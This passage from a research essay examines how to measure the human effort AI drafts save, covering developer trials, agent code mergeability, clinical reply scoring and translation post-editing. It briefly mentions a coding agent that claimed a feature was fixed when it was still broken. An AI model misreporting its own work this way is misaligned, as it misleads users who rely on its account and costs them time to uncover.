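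Counting objections also ignores how much time each one took the user. Stopping the README agent took seconds. In another example from *SWE-chat*, the agent said it had fixed a feature, but the user found it still broken and sent a screenshot. Finding that out might take a minute or half an hour. A user who gives up and writes the code by hand may send no message, so a count of objections can leave out the worst failures, just as an edit count can leave out discarded drafts.

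### Trials with software developers

A randomised trial compares the total time people take with and without the tool, including prompting, waiting, reading and false starts, so researchers don't have to decide what counts as an edit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes two such trials (METR, 2026).

In early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. They described each task in advance, and it was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when AI tools were allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. The four translators in *DivEMT* made the opposite mistake, so people's impressions of the time they saved can be wrong in either direction.

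Most of these developers used a code editor with a built-in language model, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its outputs. One spent at least an hour using AI to try to solve a problem, then reverted everything and wrote the code himself. Comparing accepted suggestions with the finished code would leave out that hour.

Where screen recordings were available, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output. If a task that takes 100 minutes without AI takes 119 with it, 9% is about 11 minutes. Without that work, the task would still take 108 minutes. This calculation is rough because the recordings cover only some of the tasks, but it suggests that reviewing and cleaning up the output accounted for only part of the extra time.

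The follow-up trial began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

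The main problem was again selection bias. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Other developers declined to join the trial for the same reason, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged more from joining.

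Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours with or without AI, and the tenth takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total time from 38 hours to 20, or by 47%, but a trial would show no saving if the developer withheld the tenth task from it. This bias is the opposite of the one caused by leaving out discarded drafts, which makes a tool look better than it is.

Even with complete participation, comparing task times would have been difficult. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some also reported differences in the quality of the finished work, such as how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, so a difference in time partly reflects a difference in what they produced.

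The developer also may not save 18 hours on the tenth task. Without AI, it might have stayed undone because nobody would have spent 20 hours on it. Epoch AI, a research group, faced this problem when it analyzed the work of engineers on OpenAI's coding agent Codex. It had language models estimate how long the engineers' output would have taken to produce without AI. Epoch AI treats the resulting saving as an upper limit, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

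METR (2026) tried a similar shortcut with its own staff's transcripts, dividing the estimated time without AI by the estimated time with it. It estimated the time with AI by adding up the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. This captures time spent giving instructions well, but it may miss long stretches of reading code without typing. These methods are much cheaper than a trial, but they rely on a guess for the most important number in the formula.

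### From passing tests to mergeable code

Most coding benchmarks measure how often an agent's code passes tests. In a real project, a maintainer also reviews each proposed change and either merges it or sends it back. METR's *Research Update* (2025) estimated how much work it would take to get code that passes the tests ready to merge.

METR gave an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two of the projects in its first trial. Human maintainers had needed 1.3 hours on average for the same tasks. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff examined 15 of its attempts by hand and judged that none was ready to merge. They estimated that a person would need, on average, 42 minutes to fix an attempt, or 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation.

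The net saving from starting with code that passed the tests is much smaller than the two-thirds suggested by comparing 26 minutes with 1.3 hours. That comparison leaves out the time spent instructing the agent and waiting for it, and the attempts that failed. METR's reviewers also had the maintainers' finished solutions beside them. A developer without one must first find out what is wrong, which can take longer than the correction if the code is unfamiliar. METR calls the estimates very rough, and those four tasks may have been easier than average.

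Maintainers' decisions about whether to merge code are a more direct measure of whether it is finished. In another study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with automatic tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They would not have merged about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their judgments. Some of these changes had poor style, but others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem.

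That inconsistency was large. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Acceptance is therefore a noisy rating. It also has only two values, so a change that needs one more line and one that needs a complete rewrite both count as rejected.

The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the code after feedback. A developer using an agent can pass on the maintainer's comments, and some rejected changes might have been accepted after one short message. METR suggests that a future study should compare how long people and agents take to reach a finished change. It also asked its reviewers to record how long each review took and to estimate how long they would have needed to write the change themselves. Together with the repair time, those figures would supply nearly all the values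 in the formula.

### How maintainers' standards become a score

The newest model in METR's study came out in September 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to make maintainers' judgments repeatable, so that people could test new models without recruiting reviewers again. They work at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each, and listed what they would look for in a review.

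Some of these criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would not merge code that failed them. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other solution receives a weighted total of the criteria it meets, including non-blockers such as readability. Ordinary tests check whether the code works. The benchmark checks the agent's own tests by running them on the original faulty code, where they should fail. Other checks limit which files the agent may change and by how much, and a language model assesses style and design.

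One task is to add a function, LOG_WARNING, that replaces every existing way of printing a warning. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the others straight to the program's error output. A user would see the same text, but if someone later changed LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of each warning would go there. The maintainer had classed this as a problem that must be fixed before the code could be merged.

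Correcting the solution takes a few small edits, so the edit distance would be tiny, but the benchmark score is zero. Neither is a good estimate of the work involved. The edit distance leaves out the time needed to spot the problem or, if nobody does, to track it down months later. The score of zero implies that the whole solution is worthless, although a single instruction would probably fix it.

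Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, uses the same method with larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, which means handling unmentioned problems that the agent could have inferred from the instructions and the existing code. For example, the prompt may describe a bug in one part of the program when a neighbouring part has the same bug. The highest score at release was 45.5%, for Claude Opus 5.5, which had scored 54.6% on the previous version. Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The share of solutions that a maintainer would merge could be higher than these scores, because a solution can clear every blocker and still lose points for style.

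The standard may now be stricter than the one projects apply. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project originally adopted, often because Cognition's checks found subtle faults in that code. In one case, an agent found a security hole that the project's maintainers had missed. A developer comparing an agent's work with what a colleague would have written therefore can't assume the colleague would have scored 100%.

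A benchmark like this helps set the quality level at which the formula compares two ways of working, but it doesn't measure the work saved. Measuring that would require some people to bring the rejected solutions up to standard, by editing the code themselves or instructing the AI, while others did the same tasks without AI. An agent that fixes one instance of a bug but misses another scores zero. A developer who already knows about the second instance can point it out in a minute, but otherwise it may go unfixed until a user reports it.

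## Predicting how much editing a draft would need

Recording real edits is expensive, and each record applies to only one draft, so someone has to correct a new set of drafts for each new model. A developer pays for a reference text once, and a program can then compare it with drafts from any number of models, including models still in training.

Seegmiller and colleagues estimate how much a clinician would edit a reply to a patient. They paid clinicians $50 for every ten replies written, and expected ten to take an hour. At that rate, 300 reference replies cost $1,500 and take 30 hours. The researchers compared those replies with drafts from 15 versions of small language models. Having clinicians edit all 4,500 drafts at the same rate would have cost $22,500 and taken 450 hours. The hospital also didn't allow the researchers' models to draft live messages.

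The weakness of this method is that a draft can differ from the reference and still be just as good. Suppose a patient asks when to take a once-daily tablet that works equally well at any hour. The reference is "Take it with breakfast." The draft is "Any time of day is fine." A doctor could send the draft unchanged, so its HTER would be zero. But turning it into the reference takes six edits (four substitutions and two deletions). The reference has five tokens, counting the full stop, so the draft's TER is 6/5, or 120%.

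Comparing meanings instead of words wouldn't solve this, because the two answers give different advice and both are right. More references would help only if one of them happened to give the same advice as the draft. Seegmiller and colleagues had one reference for each message.

### How edit-F1 works

Seegmiller and colleagues started with 610,000 messages from an American hospital's patient portal and kept 146,000 conversations in which a clinician had answered a patient. They used nearly all of these for training. The scores come from 700 messages in three test sets. For the first set, four nurses answered 300 real messages. For the second, clinicians answered 100 partly synthetic messages, which the researchers could publish. The third contains 300 replies that clinicians had actually sent.

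The scoring has three steps:

1. A program splits the clinician's reply into sentences. For each one, a judge model (a small language model trained for this task) searches the draft for content that the clinician would not have to rewrite.
2. If the judge finds such content, the sentence counts as an expected match. If not, it counts as an expected addition.
3. The program removes the matching content from the draft and counts the remaining sentences as expected deletions.

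The result is the edit-F1 score:

edit-F1 = 2 × matches ÷ (2 × matches + additions + deletions)

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of recall, the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covers, and precision, the share of the draft that the clinician would keep.

Three of the researchers labelled 450 examples to train the judge and asked clinicians about the doubtful ones. On 50 further examples, the judge agreed with the labels 96% of the time. This is good evidence that the judge can recognise matching sentences, but not that a clinician would delete everything that doesn't match.

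Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, the university's 2026 article about the study, gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and was worried about constant nausea. The AI's draft mentioned adjusting her diet, and a doctor instead asked whether she could be pregnant. Suppose the doctor's full reply had four sentences:

| Doctor's reply | Matching sentence in the draft |
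|---|---|
| I'm sorry you're feeling sick. | I'm sorry you've been feeling nauseous. |
| Could you be pregnant? | none |
| How long has this been going on? | none |
| Please call us to book a visit. | Please call the office to make an appointment. |

Suppose the draft also had four sentences of dietary advice. With two matches, two additions and four deletions, the edit-F1 is then 4 ÷ (4 + 2 + 4), or 0.4. The missing question about pregnancy lowers the score no more than a missing "I'm sorry" would.

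### Scores for models and for colleagues

The table gives edit-F1 scores on the partly synthetic messages. Where a model has two scores, the researchers prompted it with and without a list of themes that good replies often cover, such as empathy and questions about symptoms. The list raised the scores of GPT-OSS and Gemini but lowered Claude's.

| Source of the draft | Edit-F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 0.05 to 0.09 |
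| Three small local models, no adaptation (average) | 0.16 |
| The same models after training on the themes (average) | 0.20 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.22 to 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.23 to 0.26 |
| Another clinician's reply | 0.24 |

On the real messages, the local models averaged between 0.09 and 0.15. The researchers kept those messages on a secure server and didn't send them to the commercial models. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier. GPT-OSS is a model that OpenAI released for others to run, not the one behind ChatGPT.

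The last row is the most informative. Three clinicians answered the same 40 messages, and the researchers scored each clinician's replies as if they were drafts for the other two. The average score was 0.24, about the same as for the best models. If these experienced clinicians wrote good replies, a score of 0.26 doesn't show that a draft was poor.

One patient asked for something stronger for seasonal allergies. Clinician A expressed sympathy and asked which medications the patient had tried and what had helped. Clinician B asked six questions, including one about which medications had helped, then told the patient to book an appointment and to call if the symptoms got worse. By a hand count, one of A's two sentences matches one of B's eight, so turning B's reply into A's would take one addition and seven deletions. B's reply would score 2 ÷ (2 + 1 + 7), or 0.2, as a draft for A.

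Seegmiller and colleagues conclude that developers need to adapt models to individual clinicians. That follows if A would delete seven of B's sentences. But nobody asked A to edit B's reply, and A might have added a word of sympathy and sent the rest unchanged.

This kind of disagreement doesn't explain all of the mismatch. Without adaptation, the local models asked about symptoms in 2% of their replies, while clinicians did so in 36%. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of replies, and clinicians in 34%. Differences that large across hundreds of messages can't be due to who happened to write the references. Comparing drafts with separately written replies can therefore reveal a model's habits, even when it scores a particular draft unfairly.

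### The baseline behind the percentage

Seegmiller and colleagues interpret a score of 0.26 as a 26% reduction in the clinician's edits, assuming that additions and deletions count equally. This is true only when compared with deleting the whole draft and then writing the reply, which is an odd baseline. In the nausea example, that would take ten changes, six to delete the draft's sentences and four to write the reply's. The doctor instead makes two additions and four deletions, which is 40% fewer changes, hence the edit-F1 of 0.4. But a doctor who had never received a draft would have written only four sentences, so the draft adds two changes.

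The number of changes a draft saves, compared with a blank page, is:

changes saved = matches − deletions

If additions and deletions count equally, a draft saves work only when the clinician would keep more than half of it. The models' average precision was 0.22 at best, and a colleague's reply reached only 0.26. By this count, the typical draft in the study would have made more work than it saved.

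Equal weighting is probably too harsh, since deleting a sentence is usually quicker than writing one. Gemini's drafts had a precision of 0.20, or four unwanted sentences for every match. Ignoring the time spent checking the matches, such a draft breaks even if reading and deleting an unwanted sentence takes a quarter as long as writing a wanted one. If writing a sentence takes 20 seconds, the doctor has five seconds for each deletion. That is enough time to read and delete "Drink plenty of water", but not a claim about a dose that the doctor has to look up. Drafts with the same edit-F1 score can therefore either save or waste time.

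Dartmouth reports that doctors may spend longer editing the drafts than they would have spent writing replies. That is possible, but the study can't show it, because no clinician edited a model's draft and the researchers timed nobody. The article itself lists editing time as a subject for future work. The study has no editing times to support the figures given by Tim Burdick, a family doctor and one of the researchers. He guesses that drafts will bring substantial benefits once doctors have to edit less than 30% of the content. He also says that doctors he works with save about 25% of their time on shorter messages, and that the team's training method could save a busy clinician an hour or two a day.

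Sharma and colleagues did time their nine ophthalmologists, and their results show that a separately written reply can be a poor predictor of editing. The replies the doctors wrote from scratch averaged 90 characters, while GPT-4o's drafts averaged about 356. An evaluator who used those replies as references would have expected the doctors to cut about three-quarters of the text. When the doctors could edit the drafts, they changed only 34 of 144, and the final replies averaged 335 characters.

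The doctors took 27.9 seconds per question when working from a draft and 52.0 seconds when writing from scratch. They spent 50.2 seconds on each of the 34 drafts they changed, so almost all of the saving came from drafts they approved unchanged. These were general questions about cataract surgery, which a model can answer without knowing the patient, so draft replies to messages like those in Seegmiller and colleagues' data may need more editing. A separately written reply shows what a doctor would have said without seeing a draft, which can be very different from what the same doctor would bother to change in one.

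### Predicting seconds from edits

Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues collected real editing times for *Time Is Effort* and used them to build a predictor. Eight professional editors corrected three versions of 5,789 English sentences: the original and the outputs of two grammar-correction tools. A different editor handled each version of a sentence. This produced 17,367 timed corrections, or 14,112 after the researchers dropped those that took longer than 250 seconds and merged duplicates.

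The editors spent 31.2 seconds on an original sentence and 26.8 or 27.5 seconds on one that a tool had already corrected, so the tools saved about four seconds per sentence. Unlike edit-F1, this comparison uses the right baseline, which is the time the work took without a tool.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model that estimates editing time from the number and types of edits and the sentence's length. On held-out sentences, its estimates had a Pearson correlation of 0.565 with the actual times. The average error was between 16 and 19 seconds, depending on the version of the model. That is more than half the time a typical sentence took, so the estimate for any one sentence is not very reliable. Across a thousand sentences, many of these errors should cancel out.

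Most of the accuracy came from simple counts. The number of edited words correlated with time at 0.52, and the number of words in the draft at 0.43. The types of edit added little accuracy, although rewriting had a much larger estimated effect on time than correcting spelling.

The predictor also needs a corrected sentence as input, so someone still has to edit the output, though nobody has to time the editing. To rank 33 existing tools without new editing, Vadehra's team gave the predictor references that people had written independently of the tools' output, which brought back the single-reference problem.

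On two test sets, the predicted times agreed well with people's rankings of quality, with Spearman correlations of 0.96 and 0.71 (ignoring the sign). But each set had only seven entries, and a plain rate of word edits did at least as well, at 0.96 and 0.93.

The predictor failed on the other sets. In a ranking of 13 entries, it gave the best score to the uncorrected original text, which people had placed eleventh. In another ranking, of 15 entries, people placed a fluent human rewrite first and the output of GPT-3.5 second, but the predictor placed them last and second to last.

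*Time Is Effort* gives a likely reason. GPT-3.5 and the human writers had made far more changes than the other entries, and each extra change can move a sentence further from a reference, even if it improves the sentence. Unchanged text stays close to any reference that corrects it lightly. Averaging over 1,312 sentences didn't help, because the error consistently favours systems that make fewer changes.

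### Weighting edits by the thought they need

Fang and colleagues try to estimate mental effort in *MindCopilot*. Their knowledge-aware editing distance uses a language model to list the edits that would turn a suggestion into a target text, and to give each one a cost:

| Part of the edit | Points |
|---|---|
| Adding or changing a complex item, such as a technical term, name or precise number | 3 |
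| Adding or changing a simple item, such as a common noun | 1 |
| Changing the wording that connects the items | 0 to 2 |

Changing an experiment's temperature from 273 K to 298 K alters two characters, but it counts for three points because the writer has to check the number. Deletions count only as changes of wording, so removing a sentence counts for far less, relative to adding one, than it does under edit-F1.

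In the prompt's worked example, the suggestion is "The protein is transferred from the gel to the membrane", and the target has the protein "eluted from the polyacrylamide gel and immobilized on the membrane surface". Naming the type of gel adds three points and rewording the verb adds two. The example adds another point for changing "protein" to "The protein", but the suggestion already begins with those words, so the total should be five instead of six. The mistake shows how easily a list of edits can include an unnecessary one, though an error in the instructions doesn't prove that the scores are wrong.

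Fang and colleagues tested the measure on the CoAuthor logs of people revising a model's suggestions. Its Pearson correlation with editing time was 0.686, about 0.1 higher than for Levenshtein or compression distance. A linear fit using the measure would account for 47% of the variation in editing time, compared with 34% using Levenshtein distance. This is the best evidence so far that weighting edits by their difficulty helps. But the test compared each suggestion with the same person's edited version of it, so the single-reference problem didn't arise.

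The researchers' main experiment did have that problem, because it simulated the writers. They cut 60 published articles at 1,688 points, had models continue the text, and treated the original author's next words as the target. They used a language model to predict whether a writer would accept each suggestion, and the distance to estimate how much editing it would need. Without a record of the writer's earlier choices, GPT-5.1's suggestions had a higher simulated acceptance rate than Gemini 2.5 Pro's (17.6% against 14.2%) but were estimated to need more editing (11.3 against 9.2). A real author might have been happy with a sentence quite unlike the one in the article.

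The simulated decisions about acceptance have some support. The best version of the judge agreed with experts on 82% of about 1,200 examples, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.25. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when most suggestions deserve the same verdict, because even a careless judge is then usually right. In a separate study, 30 people wrote with GPT-5.1 and accepted 18.6% of its suggestions, or 21.6% when it could use their earlier choices. The simulated rates were 17.6% and 19.6%, which are close, although the texts were different. Fang and colleagues timed these 30 people's writing but didn't test whether the editing distance predicted how long the edits took.

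A measure that predicts editing time well overall may do much worse on good drafts. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) examines how volunteers edited drafts of audio description, the narration that tells blind viewers what is on screen. A new score for how much the volunteers contributed had a correlation of 0.71 with their editing time, compared with 0.68 for Levenshtein distance. Those figures cover both weak drafts, where volunteers kept an average of 67% of each draft, and better ones, where they kept 93%. Among the better drafts, the new score's correlation with editing time was only 0.40.

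## Unnecessary edits and missed errors

Counting edits to judge a draft uses the editor as a test for faults. This test can be wrong in two ways, because an editor can miss a fault or change text that was already sound.

*skLEP* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models handle Slovak, includes a small check of a native speaker's edits to its machine translations. Annotators judged whether 60 translations had needed editing, 30 that the speaker had edited and 30 that the speaker had left unchanged. They found necessary edits, unnecessary edits, missed errors, and translations that were rightly left unchanged.

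| | Needed editing | Already accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker edited it | 14 (fault corrected) | 16 (sound text changed) |
| Speaker left it alone | 1 (fault missed) | 29 (sound text left alone) |

More than half of the edited translations were accurate before the edits. The speaker missed one error, which was only a missing capital letter, and introduced another by typing a word twice.

When an editor misses an error, the edit count is too low and the draft looks better than it is. Unnecessary edits raise the count and make the draft look worse. These two mistakes can cancel out. If a draft has two errors, and the editor corrects one and rewords a good sentence, the count may be about right even though one error remains and one edit was unnecessary.

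Some edits don't fit neatly into the table, because an editor can notice a fault and replace it with another. *Post-editing quality*, a pilot study by Koponen and Salmi (2017), therefore judged both the correctness and the necessity of each edit that five students made to English–Finnish machine translations.

### From edits back to faults

Suppose a draft has 1,000 sentences, 100 of which contain an error. An editor corrects 70% of the sentences with errors and also changes 20% of the other 900. That makes 70 + 180 = 250 edited sentences, of which only 28% contained an error. If the developer then halves the number of sentences with errors, the same editor changes 35 + 190 = 225 sentences, which is only 10% fewer.

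A more relaxed editor, who changes 40% of the faulty sentences and 5% of the sound ones, would make 40 + 45 = 85 edits to the original draft. Changing the editor cuts the number of edits by two-thirds, though the draft is the same, and leaves 60 faulty sentences in the final text instead of 30.

Both counts follow the same rule:

share of sentences edited = f × d + (1 − f) × u

Here f is the share of sentences with a fault, d is the share of faulty sentences that the editor changes, and u is the share of sound sentences that the editor changes. Rearranging gives the fault rate:

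f = (share edited − u) ÷ (d − u)

For the first editor, this is (0.25 − 0.20) ÷ (0.70 − 0.20), or 10%. For the second, it is (0.085 − 0.05) ÷ (0.40 − 0.05), also 10%. An evaluator who knows d and u can get the right answer from either editor. The evaluator can estimate d by planting faults in a draft, and u by giving the editor text known to be sound. The method fails if d and u are nearly equal, because the editor then changes faulty and sound sentences about equally often.

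### Errors that doctors sent

In an experiment published in npj Digital Medicine, Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how often doctors catch planted errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages* reports that 20 primary care physicians each read 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending" them in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists as a typo in a drug's name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

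At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error. On average, they missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited, so those drafts would have counted as perfect in an edit log.

The other misses are harder to spot in a log. If at least 65% of physicians missed an error and at most 45% sent the draft untouched, then at least 20% edited the draft and still left the error in. Their logs would contain edits, perhaps ones that made the reply friendlier. An evaluator who assumed that physicians had found the error in every draft they edited would overestimate how well they were checking.

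The physicians' ratings didn't reveal the errors either. After the exercise, 75% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use and 90% that they were trustworthy. At least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had sent a reply containing an error, as had at least four of the five who didn't. The physicians rated the drafts as a set, and 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error, so they might have scored the four faulty ones lower if they had rated each draft separately. But a physician who hadn't noticed the ketoacidosis would have had no reason to mark that draft down. Combining the same person's ratings and edits therefore wouldn't solve the problem, since both depend on what that person noticed.

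Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound, and that people grow more complacent as a tool becomes more reliable. If so, d falls as f falls, and the number of faults that doctors correct will drop faster than the number of faults in the drafts as a drafting tool improves. The experiment can't confirm this, because every physician saw the same mix of good and bad drafts. The patients were also fictitious, and doctors may take more care with real ones.

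Doctors in another study caught a different kind of error much more often. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians wrote discharge notes from the same 50 AI drafts. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed them, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. Six other drafts left something out, but when the physicians wrote those notes without AI drafts, they left out the same items 21 times out of 36. So when an editor doesn't add a missing item, it may be because they wouldn't have included it anyway.

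*For the record*, a 2026 review of software that turns consultations into clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be particularly hard to catch because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. The ketoacidosis reply and the product review with the missing "not" both had this problem. Speech-recognition errors, by contrast, often produce odd words that are easy to notice. An editor's detection rate therefore depends on the kind of error, and a rate measured with typos could be far too high for omissions.

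### The worst system and the worst final text

A bad system can sometimes still be detected when editors miss errors. In *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity* (2016), Sanchez-Torron and Koehn had nine professional translators correct English–Spanish translations of news texts to full, human-like quality. The drafts came from the nine systems of graded quality described earlier. Each translator edited every sentence once and saw about the same amount of output from each system. The researchers then scored the errors left in the final text and failed any sentence that scored below 95%.

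The worst system needed the most editing, with an HTER of 50.3% compared with 40.8% for the best. It also gave the worst final text, in which 24% of sentences failed, compared with 11% for the best system. Most of the serious errors that remained were mistranslations.

HTER correctly ranked the worst system last but understated how bad it was. Its HTER was 23% higher than the best system's, while its share of failing sentences was more than twice as high. The gap in HTER would probably have been wider if the translators had corrected everything. We would expect this if editors catch a fairly constant share of faults, because they would then miss more faults in a worse draft.

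But the pattern depends on that one system. Across the other eight, the published figures show almost no correlation between HTER and the share of failing sentences. Failure rates differed significantly only between the worst system and one from the middle of the range, which had the cleanest final text.

### What editors do to good text

If an editor changes a text that has no faults, the changes can only reflect the editor's preferences, mistakes or sense of duty. The amount of editing that good text receives therefore gives a baseline for judging the edits to a machine's draft. In a study by Zouhar and colleagues, for example, editors also changed the human translation hidden among the drafts they were given.

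Fischer and Läubli (2020), in *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?*, measured this baseline at a multinational insurance company. They prepared versions of three German documents in which half the segments came from a professional translator and half from a machine translation system trained on the company's own texts. Ten of the company's in-house translators corrected these versions. Fischer and Läubli told them that the whole text was machine translation and asked them to correct spelling and grammar but not style.

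| Translation from German into | Human segments edited | Machine segments edited | HTER, human | HTER, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13% | 25% | 2.2% | 4.7% |
| French | 28% | 38% | 7.4% | 8.0% |
| Italian | 27% | 20% | 3.7% | 3.8% |

The editors made nearly as many changes to the work of a professional whom the company regularly hires as they did to the French system's output. Without that comparison, the system's HTER of 8.0% would suggest that it left them a moderate amount of repair work. For Italian, editors changed a larger share of the human segments than of the machine's, but the difference was not statistically significant. For English and French, they changed a significantly larger share of the machine's segments. But even for English, where the gap in HTER was widest, the human translation's HTER was nearly half the machine's.

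The baseline is probably too high, because the human translations had some errors. Editors flagged wrong terminology in 5% to 11% of the human segments, as well as a few omissions and typographical errors. Counting each flag as a separate segment, at most 88 of the 152 human segments they edited had one of these errors. At least 64 had none, though some of those may have had grammar or spelling errors, which the editors corrected without flagging.

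Mixing human and machine translation also created some faults. The human translator and the machine used different French terms for "sole proprietorship", and one editor, who came across the second term after three uses of the first, asked for a consistent term. An evaluator who wants a cleaner baseline could use a complete text that several people have already checked.

People can heavily edit even a published text. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) took the abstracts of 45 computer science papers from leading conferences and had GPT-4o write an alternative to each. They asked 297 people with relevant education to prepare three abstracts each for a fictional conference, and offered a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted one of the three, chosen at random. Participants who weren't told the source made an average of 310 character changes to the published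 abstracts and 245 to GPT-4o's. Judged by edit distance, GPT-4o's abstracts were therefore better than the published ones. Participants with doctorates, however, edited GPT-4o's abstracts more.

It's less clear that the changes were unnecessary. Reviewers compared each edited abstract with the published original on a scale where 50 meant equally good. For 73% of the edited human-written abstracts, a majority gave a score above 50. If those scores are right, editing improved most of the published abstracts. But reviewers favored the edited GPT-4o abstracts almost as often (71%), and a bonus for agreeing with other reviewers may have encouraged them to give the score they expected others to give. An abstract can also be good enough to publish and still have room for improvement, so editing it can be optional rather than wrong.

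### The same drafts, different editors

In Sanchez-Torron and Koehn's experiment, HTER varied more between translators than between systems. It ranged from 41% to 50% across the systems and from 34% to 54% across the translators, who all edited translations of the same source sentences.

Translators who edited less also tended to leave more failing sentences. Across the nine translators, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.6 between HTER and the share of failing sentences. The translator with the lowest HTER left 26 failing sentences, the most of any translator. Across the nine systems, the correlation is about +0.6, mostly because of the worst system. More editing was therefore a sign of a worse draft when comparing systems, but of a better final text when comparing translators. These correlations are rough because the samples are so small, and the differences in final quality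 between translators were not statistically significant.

A later experiment found the same pattern among editors. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, gave French machine translations of research abstracts about language technology to 16 experts in the field and four people with a background in translation or linguistics. Both groups had the same instructions, but the experts' average HTER was more than ten points higher than the translators' 8%. For 24 drafts that both groups had edited, annotators classified what each group did:

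| Outcome | Experts | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Fault corrected | 255 | 194 |
| Fault changed but still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Fault left alone | 68 | 131 |
| Sound text changed to an acceptable alternative | 99 | 49 |
| Sound text made wrong | 33 | 26 |

The drafts contained about 355 errors by either group's count. Translators left 37% of them alone, and experts left 19%. Experts made 115 more edits than translators. Of these, 58 addressed errors and 57 changed text that was already correct, but an edit count would treat both kinds alike.

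Differences this large can reverse a comparison between systems. The experts' HTER was 13.8% for drafts from DeepL, a commercial translation system, while the translators' HTER was 10.6% for drafts from a rival, eTranslation. A buyer comparing those two figures would choose eTranslation, although the annotators rated its drafts the worst of the three systems tested.

Minder and colleagues suggest that the translators may have followed the professional habit of making only necessary changes, or lacked the knowledge to see what was wrong. The translators made fewer changes to sound text, which supports the first explanation, but they also left many faults alone, which supports the second. The experts were also encouraged to edit abstracts of their own papers, and authors can be particular about how others describe their work. With only four translators, one careless person could account for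 much of the difference. All the critical errors in the final texts came from one abstract edited by one translator.

Hazra and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much of the variation in editing came from differences between people and how much from differences between abstracts. Almost none came from the abstracts, which they take as a sign that the amount of editing mostly reflected individual style. The abstracts accounted for so little partly because every one either came from a leading conference or was written by the same language model. If the study had included some really bad abstracts, the draft would presumably have mattered too.

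### Knowing who wrote the draft

An editor may treat the same text differently after learning its source. When Hazra and colleagues told participants that a person had written the abstract, the average edit distance for the published abstracts fell from 310 characters to 248 (20%). For GPT-4o's abstracts, disclosing the source reduced it from 245 to 211, which was not statistically significant. The gap between human and AI abstracts nearly halved and was no longer significant. An evaluator could therefore reach different conclusions about the two sources depending on whether editors were told who or what wrote the text.

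Knowing the source can also change the kind of edits people make. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) analysed 869 keystroke logs from the same experiment. It grouped keystrokes into bursts of editing, separated by pauses or jumps to another part of the text, and sorted the bursts into four families: adding text, cutting it, rewording it, and restructuring whole passages.

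Among participants with at least a master's degree, being told that AI had written the abstract reduced restructuring by 16.1 percentage points and increased substitution by 18.8. Being told that a person had written it increased restructuring by 11.1 points and reduced substitution by 17.7. Participants with less education edited in much the same way whatever the source.

Da Silva and colleagues interpret this as stigma against AI text. These editors may instead have expected AI text to be well organised but badly worded, and so looked for bad wording. The logs are consistent with both explanations, but either would distort an edit count, because replacing ten words one at a time can give the same edit distance as reorganising a sentence, even though the two edits address very different problems.

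The study also found that editing tended to lower the scores of the best passages on automatic measures of features such as how clearly a sentence shows who is doing what. This is weaker evidence of harmful editing than it seems, because a passage with an exceptionally high score is likely to score lower after almost any change, and no reader judged whether the passages had become worse.

### Starting from a draft

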